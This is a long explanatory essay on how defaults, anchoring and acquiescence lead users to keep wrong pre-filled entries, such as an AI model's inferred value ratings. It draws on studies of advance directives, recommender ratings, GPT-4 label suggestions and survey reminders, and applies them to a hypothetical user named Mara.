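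To test whether the order of thoughts causes the default effect, the researchers told another 126 people which reasons to list first. The default effect was 39 percentage points when participants began with reasons for the installed bulbs, but 7 points when they began with reasons for the other bulbs. The 7-point effect could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that a default can change which reasons come to mind, but the scenario favored that explanation because the bulbs were already in the ceiling, switching was easy, and a contractor who offers both types has hardly recommended either. People also don't always know why they chose something, so their ratings are a weak test of effort and advice. With only about 30 people in each version of the last experiment, the 7-point gap is imprecise. Dinner and colleagues expect all three causes to matter, to degrees that vary with the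 situation.

### What "inferred from your answers" might do

None of these participants saw an entry that an AI had inferred about them, so we can only predict the effect of Mara's note by reasoning from the three causes.

Tapping to change an entry is easy, but deciding what to enter takes effort. To replace the 2, Mara has to place herself on a six-point scale, and she has 19 more entries to review. The note suggests that the system has already done this work. Changing an entry would take more effort if she could do it only by asking the assistant.

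An employer that pre-selects a pension fund seems to recommend it, while an assistant that enters a 2 for nature is making a claim about how much Mara cares about nature, and citing her own answers in the note as evidence. Mara knows more about her values than the assistant does, so its claim should carry less weight than financial advice. However, she may assume that she said something to that effect, or that the assistant found a pattern she had missed. She would be less likely to think so if she could see in the note that the rating was based on three answers about her farm, her Sundays and her paperwork.

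The words "your answers" also make the 2 look like her own rating, though she never rated anything, so changing it could feel like contradicting herself. If query theory is right, she will first look for reasons the 2 fits. She has never joined a conservation group, she sprays her fields, and she grumbles about environmental rules. By the time she thinks of the hedges she planted, the 2 may seem defensible. On a blank form, she might have thought of the hedges first. All of these reasons could be true, so reading the entry carefully might not stop her from keeping the 2.

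### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared people who had to opt out of an option with people who had to opt in. On average, the two groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

For yes-or-no choices, the researchers calculated d from the two groups' shares with an arcsine transformation, which in its usual form is

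d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

where p₁ is the share choosing the option when it is the default and p₂ the share choosing it when it is not. A d of 0.68 therefore means that an option chosen by 33 per cent of people without the default would be chosen by 67 per cent with it. An option that starts at 10 per cent would rise to 38 per cent, or to between 31 and 45 per cent if we use the ends of the confidence interval. In the 38 sets of results with a yes-or-no outcome, the gap averaged 27 percentage points.

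These figures probably overstate the difference between a pre-filled entry and a blank one, because they compare two opposite defaults. Johnson and Goldstein's (2003) experiment on organ donation also included a neutral form, which required an active choice. Participants imagined moving to a new state and said whether they would be donors. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports that 82 per cent agreed when donating was the default, 42 per cent when not donating was, and 79 per cent with the neutral form. The two defaults differ by 40 points, but compared with the neutral form, the default to donate raised agreement by only 3 points, while the default not to donate lowered it by 37. Most people were willing to donate anyway, so a default in favour had little left to change. Similarly, pre-filling an entry in Mara's profile is harmless when the entry is correct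 but can do damage when it is wrong.

Johnson and Goldstein's better-known result compares countries. Donor rates reach the high nineties where people have to opt out and are far lower where they have to opt in. Those rates include people who never read a form, so the gap is weak evidence of what Mara will do once she has opened her profile.

The effect also varies widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear default effect, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed that the default made people less likely to choose the option. In one of the studies that White and colleagues describe, 52 per cent of parents agreed to have their sons vaccinated against the human papillomavirus when vaccination was the default, compared with 75 per cent when it was not. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that 64 per cent of the variation was between studies reported in the same article, which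 often differed only in some details of their design. The average is therefore a poor predictor of the effect on any particular review screen.

Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and apparently smaller ones on environmental choices, although the environmental result was close to the threshold of statistical significance. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold environmental preferences more strongly. If that is right, defaults should have less influence on values that people feel strongly about, such as Mara's concern for nature.

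The researchers also had two trained coders rate how far each study's default involved effort, a recommendation or a sense of ownership. Defaults that looked like recommendations had larger effects, with each point on a scale from 0 to 2 adding about 0.3 to d. Defaults that looked like the status quo had a similar advantage, but this result became uncertain in a stricter analysis. Trust matters for recommendations, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Users who are suspicious of AI may therefore correct more of the pre-filled entries.

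The effort needed to change the default made no measurable difference, probably because it hardly varied between the studies. It can vary enormously outside the laboratory. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then began requiring a notarised statement. The difference in effort between tapping a number and arguing with a chatbot is smaller than that, but it may still be larger than any difference among the 58 results.

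Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that unpublished failures had inflated the average default effect. This is a common concern about research on nudges, the small design changes that steer people without taking options away, because journals prefer to publish successes. If failures were going unpublished, small studies with weak effects would be rare in the literature. The researchers instead found a slight shortage of studies with larger effects, and they suggest that people don't bother to report yet another strong default effect. A method that estimates missing studies added eight with larger effects, which raised d to 0.80. A separate test found no asymmetry, and studies with more than 1,000 people did not differ reliably from smaller ones.

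That explanation is convenient, and tests of this kind are unreliable when results vary this widely, as Jachimowicz and colleagues acknowledge for one of these tests. Reports from researchers who publish everything they ran, and large trials that repeat small ones, are more informative. Research on defaults has examples of both, and they still found effects, though smaller ones.

### Two seconds or six

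White and colleagues suspected that defaults work mainly on people in a hurry. In four experiments, people who had earned a ten-cent bonus decided whether to give it to a charity, but in two of the experiments they only imagined doing so. The default was to donate the money for half of them and to keep it for the others. In three of the experiments, some participants had two seconds to decide and others had as long as they liked.

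The researchers then pooled these results with those of their pilot studies, for a total of 2,359 people. With two seconds to decide, 78 per cent donated when donating was the default and 33 per cent when it was not, a gap of 45 points. With unlimited time, the figures were 61 and 51 per cent. This 10-point gap was statistically reliable only in the pooled data. In the largest single experiment, with 637 Americans, the gap with unlimited time was 2 points.

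The 45-point gap probably exaggerates the effect of haste on people's choices. In the largest experiment, the page moved on when the time was up, which left the default in place for anyone who hadn't clicked. In an earlier experiment, people with the two-second limit took 2.0 seconds on average, with little variation, so many of them may have run out of time. The default effect was also larger among people who didn't know about the limit (65 points) than among those who did (46 points), as one would expect if the deadline took some people by surprise. White and colleagues instead think that people who knew about the limit tried to correct for its influence, and they point out that participants with little time did not report feeling less able to decide.

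In two of the experiments, people with unlimited time used only about six seconds. Schwartz's respondents take four to eight seconds per item, so someone who reviews a value profile at a normal questionnaire pace resembles the unhurried group. If defaults affect value ratings the way they affect ten-cent donations, a pre-filled rating would have only a modest effect on that person.

Quick onboarding can easily push users below that pace. If Mara scrolls through 20 entries in 40 seconds and presses "Continue", she spends an average of two seconds on each. Unlike White's participants, she has no timer to stop her from pausing at an entry that looks odd. But she has a reason not to pause if the app presents the review as the last step before she can write her letter.

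More time does not always help. Dinner and colleagues timed 126 people in a version of the light-bulb experiment. The slower half took about a minute and kept the default as often as the faster half, who took about 23 seconds. White and colleagues reply that even the faster half was too slow to show an effect. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* (2019) reports a trial in which seriously ill patients either had to answer intuitively or were encouraged to deliberate, and both groups expressed similar preferences about life support. That trial was not about defaults, but it suggests that time helps most when people know what they want and need a moment to say so. Most people probably know whether they would give ten cents to a children's charity, but they may be less sure what care they want when they are dying.

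### Choosing end-of-life care on a pre-ticked form

People use an advance directive to state what medical care they want if they become unable to decide for themselves. They may have to choose between comfort and a longer life, so a pre-ticked directive is the closest thing to a pre-filled value that researchers have tested with real consequences.

In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) recruited 132 outpatients with incurable chest diseases, mostly lung cancer and chronic lung disease. They randomly gave each patient one of three legally valid forms. One form had comfort already ticked as the overall goal of care, another had longer life ticked, and the standard form had nothing ticked. All three offered the same options. To reject a ticked option, patients crossed it out and initialed another.

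The forms stated the drawback of each goal. *A Randomized Trial of Default Options in Advance Directives* (2011), a conference abstract on the same trial, quotes the forms as saying that the comfort goal applied "even if that means not living as long", and that the other goal applied even if it meant more pain and suffering. Patients had days to complete the form, were encouraged to talk to their families and doctors, and needed two witnesses or a notary.

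A larger trial by Halpern, Small and colleagues, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), used the same three types of form with 515 patients, most of whom had cancer, at 20 clinics. The table covers the patients who returned valid forms, 94 in the first trial and 264 in the second.

| Option ticked on the form | Chose comfort, 2013 | Chose comfort, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
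| Comfort | 77% | 63.5% |
| None | 61% | 49.5% |
| Longer life | 43% | 37.5% |

Patients kept the comfort default in 77 per cent of cases in the first trial and 63.5 per cent in the second. They kept the default for longer life in at most 57 and 62.5 per cent of cases. These figures are upper limits because patients who did not choose comfort may have left the overall goal open. The share choosing comfort differed between the opposite defaults by 34 points in the first, smaller trial and 26 points in the second, larger one. This is fairly reassuring about the risk that small studies exaggerate effects, since the effect shrank but stayed close to the average in the meta-analysis. Each default changed the result by 12 to 18 points compared with the form that had nothing ticked.

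The table covers only patients who returned a valid form. Many did not, including 46 per cent of those analysed in the second trial. Counting them all as not choosing comfort reduces the gap between the opposite defaults to 19 points in the first trial and 12 in the second. This probably understates the effect, since a patient who doesn't return a form hasn't made a choice.

After the first trial, an investigator telephoned the patients who had returned their forms, explained the defaults, read each patient's choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider. One named a different person to make decisions for him, and the other never sent in a new form, so no one changed a choice about care. Patients were equally satisfied with their planning whichever form they had received, with average scores above 4.5 out of 5.

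Halpern and colleagues conclude that patients were content to let the defaults guide them. The phone call is weaker evidence for this than it seems. By then the patients had signed a legal document in front of witnesses, and changing it meant doing new paperwork. Their signed answer had become the status quo, so they would have tended to keep it for the same reasons people keep a default. They might have responded differently if they had heard about the defaults before signing.

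The choices had little effect on patients' later care or outcomes. In the 2020 trial, which followed patients for a median of 18 months, neither default reduced the number of days they spent alive and out of hospital. The groups also did not differ in quality of life, place of death, hospital admissions or the cost of hospital care. Halpern had expected the comfort default to bring some of these benefits, as he explained in *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020). One likely reason for the small effect is that doctors and relatives also influence care, and patients receive much of it while they can still speak for themselves. No doctor or relative influences Mara's assistant, which applies the 2 every time it writes for her. A wrong entry could therefore have more influence on her letters than a directive has on a patient's care, although much less is at stake.

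### Preferences that form when someone asks

Halpern and colleagues argue that patients construct their preferences as they fill in the form, and that their choices "do not necessarily reflect deep-seated, well-ordered values". People rarely choose end-of-life care and get almost no feedback on the choice, whereas they choose restaurant meals often and soon know whether they chose well. Patients may therefore start the form with no preference about their care and work one out from whatever is in front of them, including the ticked box. This would explain why the defaults changed so many answers to such an important question, and why patients were satisfied afterwards.

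The trials also suggest that about two-thirds of patients in 2013 and three-quarters in 2020 had a preference strong enough to override the default. In 2013, 43 per cent chose comfort although the form favoured longer life, and 23 per cent did not choose comfort although the form had it ticked. If we assume that defaults never put people off an option, both groups would have given the same answer on either form, and only the other 34 per cent depended on the default. The same calculation for 2020 gives 26 per cent.

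Even the patients who followed the default may have had a preference. Some probably took the ticked box as medical advice from a hospital they trusted, which is sensible if you are unsure what a ventilator would do for you. Others may have had a preference too weak to make them cross anything out. We can't distinguish between these cases using only the share of people who follow a default.

*Structuring healthcare advance directives* (2023), a study of Chinese cancer patients, found that 33 per cent chose comfort when it was the default, compared with 16 per cent on a form without a default. When longer life was the default, 66 per cent chose it, compared with 37 per cent on a form without a default. But the study had two forms without a default, and 58 per cent chose longer life on one and 37 per cent on the other. A form without a default can evidently influence people too, for example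 through the order of its options.

Values in Schwartz's sense should be more settled than this, because people act on them all the time and have many chances to learn what matters to them. Mara, for example, has made decisions about her land every year of her working life. People may still have to construct the exact rating, because they don't ordinarily think of themselves as a 4 on security. They may also never have thought about some of the 19 values, such as face, the wish to avoid humiliation.

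### Can an entry be wrong if the user had no settled view?

So far, "wrong" has meant clearly different from the rating Mara would have given on a blank form. This definition is doubtful if she constructs her rating on the spot, because the blank form would then help produce her answer too, and there would be no special reason to treat that answer as the true one.

A better test is whether Mara would give roughly the same rating under different conditions. Suppose she rated nature on a blank form, on another with the items in a different order, and again a month later. If she answered 5, 5 and 4, she would have a settled view, and the pre-filled 2 would be wrong even if she kept it on the review screen. Her actions are also evidence. Someone who gives up part of a field to plant hedges is unlikely to be a 2 on nature, even if she accepts that rating on a busy afternoon.

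Suppose instead that she rated face 2, 5 and 3. No number would then be right, and a pre-filled 4 would not be wrong in the way the 2 for nature is. It would still misdescribe her, because it implies a fairly definite view that she doesn't have. The accurate entry would be "no settled view", which a scale from 1 to 6 can't record.

People with firm views can still keep a default because they are in a hurry, can't be bothered to change it, or assume the system knows something they don't. Keeping an entry therefore doesn't show that a user had no firm view or that the entry was right. To show that a user has no settled view, a company would need evidence that the user's answers change when the form changes.

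Mara might be happy with the 4 for face, as the patients were with their directives, but she might have been just as happy with a 2 if the assistant had guessed that.

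## How far users move a pre-filled rating

Suppose Mara decides that the pre-filled 2 for nature is wrong and taps it. A scale from 1 to 6 opens with the 2 still highlighted. She would have chosen 5 on a blank form, but anchoring research suggests that she may now choose 4 or even 3 because she saw the 2 first.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made anchoring famous in 1974 with an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. The number on the wheel influenced the estimates, even though participants believed it was random. Mara's pre-filled 2 is harder to dismiss because the assistant claims to have inferred it from her answers.

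### Why people stop short

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move towards a better answer and stop too soon. In one version, they stop at the first answer that seems acceptable. Suppose Mara would accept 4, 5 or 6 as a fair description of herself. Moving up from 2, she stops at 4. If the assistant had entered a 6, she would have left it alone. How far short she stops then depends on how precise her view is, and if only a 5 seems right to her, she will move all the way to 5.

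People may also stop early because a large change feels extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) tested this by using the last digit of participants' phone numbers, a cue they could see was random, to make an adjustment seem more or less extreme. On Mara's form, a rating of 2 can rise by at most four points, so a three-point change could feel drastic to her, as if she were telling the assistant that it had got her completely wrong.

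The other main account is selective recall. Asking whether the anchor could be right brings to mind facts that fit it, and people base their answer on those facts. As in query theory, Mara would think of the fields she sprays before she thought of her hedges, and might sincerely conclude that 4 is the right rating for her.

If insufficient adjustment is the cause, Mara still has her old view of herself and just hasn't reported it. Asking herself whether a higher number would fit better should get her closer to 5. If selective recall is the cause, the 2 has changed what she thinks, at least for the moment. She could think of more reasons for a low rating the longer she considers it, so she would have to look for evidence for a higher one. A reason printed beside the rating, such as "uses pesticides", should also do more harm under selective recall, because it adds a fact that supports the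 2.

Both processes could affect the same rating. Mara may also give the 2 some weight as information, as she might a remark from a friend who knows her well.

### Measuring the pull

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) developed a way to measure anchoring. They first had one group estimate a set of uncertain quantities without any anchor. From these estimates they took the 15th and 85th percentiles as a low and a high anchor, so both numbers were ones that some people had considered plausible. Other participants judged whether the true value was above or below one of the anchors, and then gave their own estimate. The anchoring index is

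index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the two groups' answers were as far apart as the anchors. The usual human figure is about 0.49, which *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses as a benchmark for testing language models.

We can turn the index into a prediction for one person by treating her answer as a weighted average:

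answer = (1 − a) × own view + a × anchor

Here a is the weight of the anchor. If two groups have the same average view but see different anchors, subtracting one group's average answer from the other's cancels out their own views. This leaves a times the distance between the anchors, so a equals the index. If Mara's own view is 5, the anchor is 2 and a = 0.49, her answer is 0.51 × 5 + 0.49 × 2, or about 3.5.

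The 0.49 figure comes from questions about general facts that few people know, such as the length of the Mississippi. Mara knows herself much better than most people know such facts, so the anchor might influence her less.

### Anchors and self-knowledge

In *What have I just done?*, Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015) tested whether anchors affect what people say about their own recent behaviour. In one experiment, students walked up 23 stairs. At the top, an experimenter asked some of them whether they had climbed more or fewer than 11 stairs, and others whether they had climbed more or fewer than 35. All the students then estimated the number. The averages were 19.9 after the low anchor and 28.0 after the high one. Dividing the difference between the averages by the difference between the anchors gives an anchoring index of 0.34 (8.1/24).

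The paper does not report medians, so this calculation uses averages and is only roughly comparable with the 0.49. The same method gives 0.23 for students estimating how many anagrams they had just been given, and 0.58 for online participants estimating how many of 22 easy sums they had solved correctly. Everyone in the analysis of the sums had solved all 22.

In a final experiment by Cheek and colleagues, the anchors affected people's judgements of their own behaviour as much as their judgements of someone else's. This is discouraging for Mara. But people don't normally count stairs, so having climbed them gives little protection against a misleading number, whereas Mara has been making decisions about her land for years.

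Research on whether knowledge protects people from anchoring is mixed. Cheek and colleagues describe a study of Germans estimating prices around the introduction of the euro. Before the change, anchors affected their estimates in euros more than in marks. A few months after it, marks had become the less familiar currency and the pattern had reversed. But other researchers have found anchoring among judges, doctors and estate agents working in their own fields.

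Whether a pre-filled rating is too high or too low may also affect how well users correct it. Participants who had solved the sums gave an average of 15.9 without an anchor, 16.5 after the low anchor of 11, and 29.2 after the high anchor of 33. The low anchor had no measurable effect, so the index of 0.58 comes entirely from the high one. Jacowitz and Kahneman also found that high anchors had more influence. If ratings work the same way, Mara would do better at correcting the 2 for nature than the 5 that the assistant invented for "Be wealthy". However, Cheek and colleagues suggest that high anchors may have more influence because estimates of a quantity have a lower limit. A rating scale also has an upper limit, so the difference could disappear.

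Even absurd anchors had some effect. When asked whether they had solved more or fewer than minus 128 sums, people estimated 19.7 on average. When the anchor was 172, they estimated 24.1. The 4.4-point difference is statistically reliable but only 1.5 per cent of the distance between the anchors. Implausible anchors evidently lose most of their influence, but every number on a six-point scale looks like a rating somebody could have given.

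### An edit that keeps part of the error

The table shows what Mara would enter for nature at different values of a, assuming she rounds to the nearest whole number because the form doesn't accept 3.5.

| Weight of the anchor (a) | Source of the value | Calculated answer | Rating entered | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Hypothetical | 4.7 | 5 | None |
| 0.23 | Anagrams | 4.3 | 4 | 1 point |
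| 0.34 | Stairs | 4.0 | 4 | 1 point |
| 0.49 | General facts | 3.5 | 4 | 1 point |
| 0.58 | Sums | 3.3 | 3 | 2 points |

Any weight between about 0.17 and 0.5 gives the same rating of 4, so Mara's result does not depend much on which of these studies is the best guide. Below 0.17, rounding removes the error completely. Because of rounding, a guess that is one point off changes the rating she enters only if a exceeds 0.5. In this simple model, anchoring mostly interferes with the correction of large errors.

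Mara has moved the rating from "not like me" to "moderately like me", which removes two of the three points of error. If her ratings average 4, though, Schwartz's scoring would still show nature as only average in importance to her. The assistant would no longer assume she cares little about nature, but it would still have no reason to mention the hedges in a letter.

The edit makes the entry look like Mara's considered view. It also makes the assistant's guess look more accurate than it was, because the guess was three points off and the recorded correction is only two points.

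### Ratings of films and television programmes

The weighted average is only a model, and it would be more convincing if people's ratings of their own tastes followed it. Recommender systems, which predict how much a user will like a film or product, offer a good test because they often show the predicted rating where the user enters her own.

Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. When people saw no prediction, they mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When the researchers showed them a false prediction one point above or below their original rating, they tended to shift their rating in the direction of the prediction.

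This study is close to Mara's situation because it compares people's ratings with their own earlier ones, so nobody has to decide how good the film really is. The participants had an earlier answer to remember, but the false prediction still influenced them. However, the study varied the predictions by only one point, so it provides little evidence about an error as large as Mara's.

In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) had people rate television programmes immediately after watching them, to rule out poor memory as the explanation. In the first of three experiments, everyone watched the same episode. The researchers told some viewers that a recommender system predicted they would rate it 1.5 out of 5, and told others 4.5, regardless of their tastes. In the second experiment, they shifted a working recommender system's predictions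 up or down. In the third, they varied the size of the shift for the same person.

Viewers' ratings moved towards the number they had seen. The effect was linear over the range tested, so a prediction that was twice as far off moved ratings about twice as far. The weighted average predicts this when a is constant, and it suggests that Mara would not avoid being influenced by a bad guess just because it was three points off. The results with extreme anchors for sums show that the linear pattern must stop holding at some distance, but probably not within a six-point scale.

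The researchers also varied how reliable the system seemed by telling some viewers that it was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. The effect depended on how reliable viewers thought the system was, and Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that it is not purely numerical. Viewers seem to have treated the prediction partly as information about themselves. A company that presents its assistant as an excellent judge of character may therefore make the assistant's wrong guesses harder to correct.

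In a later study by the same group, each additional star in a song's recommendation raised the amount participants were willing to pay for it by 10 to 15 per cent, according to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School. This effect is harder to attribute to carelessness with a rating scale.

Tastes are an imperfect stand-in for values. A viewer who has just seen an episode has to rate it on the spot and may have no firm opinion. Mara's concern for nature has a long history, so I expect the pre-filled 2 to influence her less than a false prediction influenced those viewers. For a value she has never thought about, such as face, the television experiments may be a fair guide.

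### Labels suggested by an AI

None of these systems was a language model. Two studies have tested what people do with a language model's suggestions they can change, but the participants were labelling texts.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators produced over 7,000 annotations. In the main part, annotators read excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each of the 200 excerpts. Some worked without help. The others received GPT-4's suggestions in one of three forms: a list of suggested tags, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or labels already highlighted on the form, which is the closest of the three to a pre-filled profile.

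A majority of the five annotators chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, and between 81 and 87 per cent when they saw its suggestions, depending on the form of assistance. All five chose 8 per cent of the labels unaided, and 38 per cent when the labels were already highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI evidently didn't make them much more independent.

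The annotators took their time, averaging 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 seconds with the highlighted labels, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about the quality of the suggestions. They also felt more confident with help. A user who takes time over a profile and feels sure of the result may therefore still have followed the assistant's guesses.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels with F1, where 1 is perfect. The same labels scored 0.47 against those of people who had worked alone, but 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a list. On a smaller scale, Mara's 4 makes the assistant's guess look closer to her view than it was.

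In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions, which they were told to check and correct. Their average agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa to correct for chance agreement, was 0.439 without suggestions and 0.715 with them.

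One expert's agreement with the model rose only from 59.6 to 62.2 per cent, while another's rose from 29.0 to 84.4 per cent. Some of that difference may come from the interviews, since nobody labelled the same one twice. The experts worked at 225 words per minute with suggestions and 96 without, whereas Schroeder's annotators saved no time.

In an earlier stage of the same study, two experts drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's list in front of them, and two did so without it. The pair with the list mostly merged or deleted its topics and ended up with 12, while the other pair had 27. The final list of 20 that all four agreed on included five topics GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance. With two people in each group, this is little more than an anecdote, but Mara could easily adjust the 20 entries in front of her and likewise never think of something important that isn't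 there.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. The suggestions probably caused the higher agreement, but some may have helped experts notice topics they had overlooked, which would be an improvement. Because a label is either present or absent, these studies can't distinguish an answer that moved partway toward a suggestion from a suggestion that someone simply kept, so neither study gives a value of *a* for Mara's rating.

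The annotators also had less reason than Mara to resist the AI's suggestions. When an expert and GPT-4 disagree about a paragraph's topic, either could be right, and the topic definitions leave room for argument. But Mara is normally a better judge than her assistant of how much she cares about nature. Schroeder and colleagues think that people with a personal connection to the material might respond differently from paid annotators.

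## Why users say yes to a wrong statement about themselves

The assistant could put each rating into words instead of showing Mara a scale. For example, it could say "Caring for nature is not a priority for you" and ask "Is this right?" Mara then couldn't stop halfway between the assistant's guess and her own view, but if she said yes to a wrong statement, she would leave the whole error in place.

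Survey researchers have long studied questions like this one, which ask people to agree or disagree with a single statement. To answer properly, a person has to understand the statement, recall the relevant facts, weigh them and choose a response. *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015) describes two ways in which people agree too easily. One is acquiescence, which is agreeing out of habit, to be liked, or to avoid an argument with whoever is asking. The other is satisficing, which is giving an acceptable answer with little effort. Mara would be satisficing if she tapped "Yes" as soon as the statement about nature sounded plausible.

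### Measuring agreement for its own sake

To measure acquiescence, researchers give some people a statement and others its negation, chosen at random. Without acquiescence, the share of people who accept the statement would equal the share who reject the negation, so

acquiescence bias = share accepting the statement − share rejecting its negation

Suppose 40 per cent of users accept "Caring for nature is not a priority for you", but only 30 per cent of a similar group reject "Caring for nature is a priority for you". The difference of 10 percentage points is the bias towards saying yes. If the bias is equally strong for both wordings, the true share of users who don't prioritise caring for nature is 35 per cent, halfway between the two figures.

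*Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2023, corrected in 2025) used this design for political rumours and facts. For example, some respondents judged the claim that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others the claim that he had not. Hill and Roberts concluded that acquiescence inflates estimates of false beliefs by up to 50 per cent.

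Part of that effect may come from careless respondents. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) reanalysed Hill and Roberts's 2020 US survey, in which the bias averaged 14.7 points. The survey company had recorded the education level of 14 of the 2,055 respondents as −3105. With those 14 removed, acquiescence was highest among people with postgraduate degrees, the opposite of what decades of research would suggest. Hill and Roberts published a correction and said that their main findings still stood.

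Cruz and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two online panels. On the original platform, the bias was 11.7 points, and the odd result for postgraduates appeared again. On a panel known for better responses, the bias was 4.9 points and was not linked to education. The researchers blame inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom probably claimed degrees they didn't have. Keeping only people who passed every attention check weakened the odd result on the original platform but did not eliminate it.

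A bias of 4.9 points, split equally between the two wordings, raises the share of people who accept a statement by only about 2.5 points. Acquiescence alone would therefore cause few false confirmations among attentive users, who also know more about their own values than about a papal endorsement. Users who tap through 20 questions to reach the letter-writing screen may behave more like the careless panel.

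Asking about a false statement may also make it more believable. *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?* (Clifford and Sullivan, 2023) found that people who answered a standard question about a conspiracy theory were more likely to endorse it later. A question that asked people to choose between the conspiracy and an ordinary explanation did not have this effect.

### A survey that was wrong about people's benefits

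Researchers rarely have records that show whether a statement someone accepts about herself is true. Eggs and Jäckle had them because of a mistake in "Labour Market and Social Security", a German survey that interviews the same households every year. Its interviewers remind people of their previous answer before asking about the present, to help them remember and avoid spurious changes between years. Before the fourth round, a processing error affected 393 households that had reported in the third that their unemployment benefit had ended. The interviewer told the head of each household that, according to their last interview, they had still been receiving the benefit then, and asked when it had stopped.

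The interviewer made a false statement about these people and attributed it to their own earlier answers, much as Mara sees "inferred from your answers" under her 2 for nature. Only 30 per cent objected. Another 47 per cent said the benefit had ended between the two interviews, 18 per cent said they were still receiving it, and 5 per cent said it had stopped and started again.

Some of them were right not to object. Eggs and Jäckle checked official records for 354 of the households and found that 74 had been receiving the benefit at the time of the third interview. For those 74, the reminder was true and their earlier answer had been wrong. The table shows how they and the rest of the 354 responded.

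| What the records show | Households | Accepted the reminder | Objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder true | 74 | 92% | 8% |
| Reminder false | 280 | 64% | 36% |

Nearly two-thirds of the people who heard a false reminder did not contradict it. The interviewer never asked them whether it was correct, so they had to interrupt the question to correct it. A review screen with "Yes" and "No" buttons of the same size makes objecting much easier and would probably catch more errors. Mara would be in a position more like the interviewees' if the assistant wrote, "Nature isn't a priority for you. Shall I leave it out of this letter?" She could answer the question about the letter without noticing that she hadn't corrected the statement about her values.

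Eggs and Jäckle also describe an unpublished American study by Aughinbaugh and Gardecki (2008), in which a survey gave 610 people outdated information about their benefits. Only a third corrected it. Those researchers had no official records, so some who accepted the information may have been right. Still, the similar result suggests that the German wording was not the only cause.

If Mara responded to her profile as the German households did to their reminders, she would accept about 11 of her 12 correct entries and five of her eight wrong ones. About 32 per cent of the entries she accepted would be wrong, compared with 40 per cent of the whole profile, so her acceptance would be only slight evidence that an entry was right.

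Among the 280 households, 12 per cent of those who had accepted the false reminder then misreported whether they were currently receiving the benefit, compared with 1 per cent of those who had objected. The reminder may not have caused all of these errors, since people who were confused about last year's benefits may also have been confused about this year's.

Eggs and Jäckle nevertheless support reminders. They cite an earlier experiment in which reminders substantially reduced the number of people who failed to report a benefit, without leading more people to claim one they had not received. Of the 74 households that wrongly left out the benefit in the third round, 68 accepted the reminder that corrected the omission. A correct pre-filled entry could likewise help a user who would otherwise forget something important about herself.

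### Tangled histories and lazy respondents

Laziness does not seem to be the main explanation for the German result. If it were, people who cut corners elsewhere in the interview should have accepted the false reminder more often. Eggs and Jäckle looked at who rounded most of the sums of money they reported, gave the same answer all the way down a list, often said "don't know" or refused to answer, or seemed uninterested to the interviewer. None of these measures predicted acceptance. People who rounded a lot accepted the false reminder somewhat less often than the others (55 against 66 per cent), although the gap could be due to chance. Education and age made no clear difference either.

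The complexity of a person's history mattered much more. Of the people who had gone on and off the benefit several times around the date of the third interview, 84 per cent accepted the false reminder, compared with 60 per cent of the others. With other characteristics held constant, each additional period on the benefit raised the probability of acceptance by about 18 percentage points. People whose benefit had ended one to three months before the third interview were also more likely to accept the reminder (80 per cent) than those whose benefit had ended at least 14 months before it (48 per cent). Eggs and Jäckle conclude that people with complicated histories found it hard to recall any one period, so the reminder seemed plausible to them.

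This does not rule out satisficing, because people are expected to take more shortcuts when a question is hard, and working out the dates of several periods on benefits is hard. The measures of effort were indirect, and Eggs and Jäckle acknowledge that interviewers may misjudge how motivated someone is. A modest effect could also easily go unnoticed among 280 households. But the results are evidence against the idea that false confirmations come mainly from a careless minority. A company that discarded the answers of users who seemed careless would probably still have most of the false confirmations.

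Personality may have played a part. Agreeable people accepted the false reminder more often in one analysis, but the link was no longer reliable once the researchers controlled for other personality traits. Forgetting can't explain everything either. Almost half of the people who had been off the benefit for more than a year by the third interview still accepted the reminder, and many of them may have said yes just because the question implied it was true.

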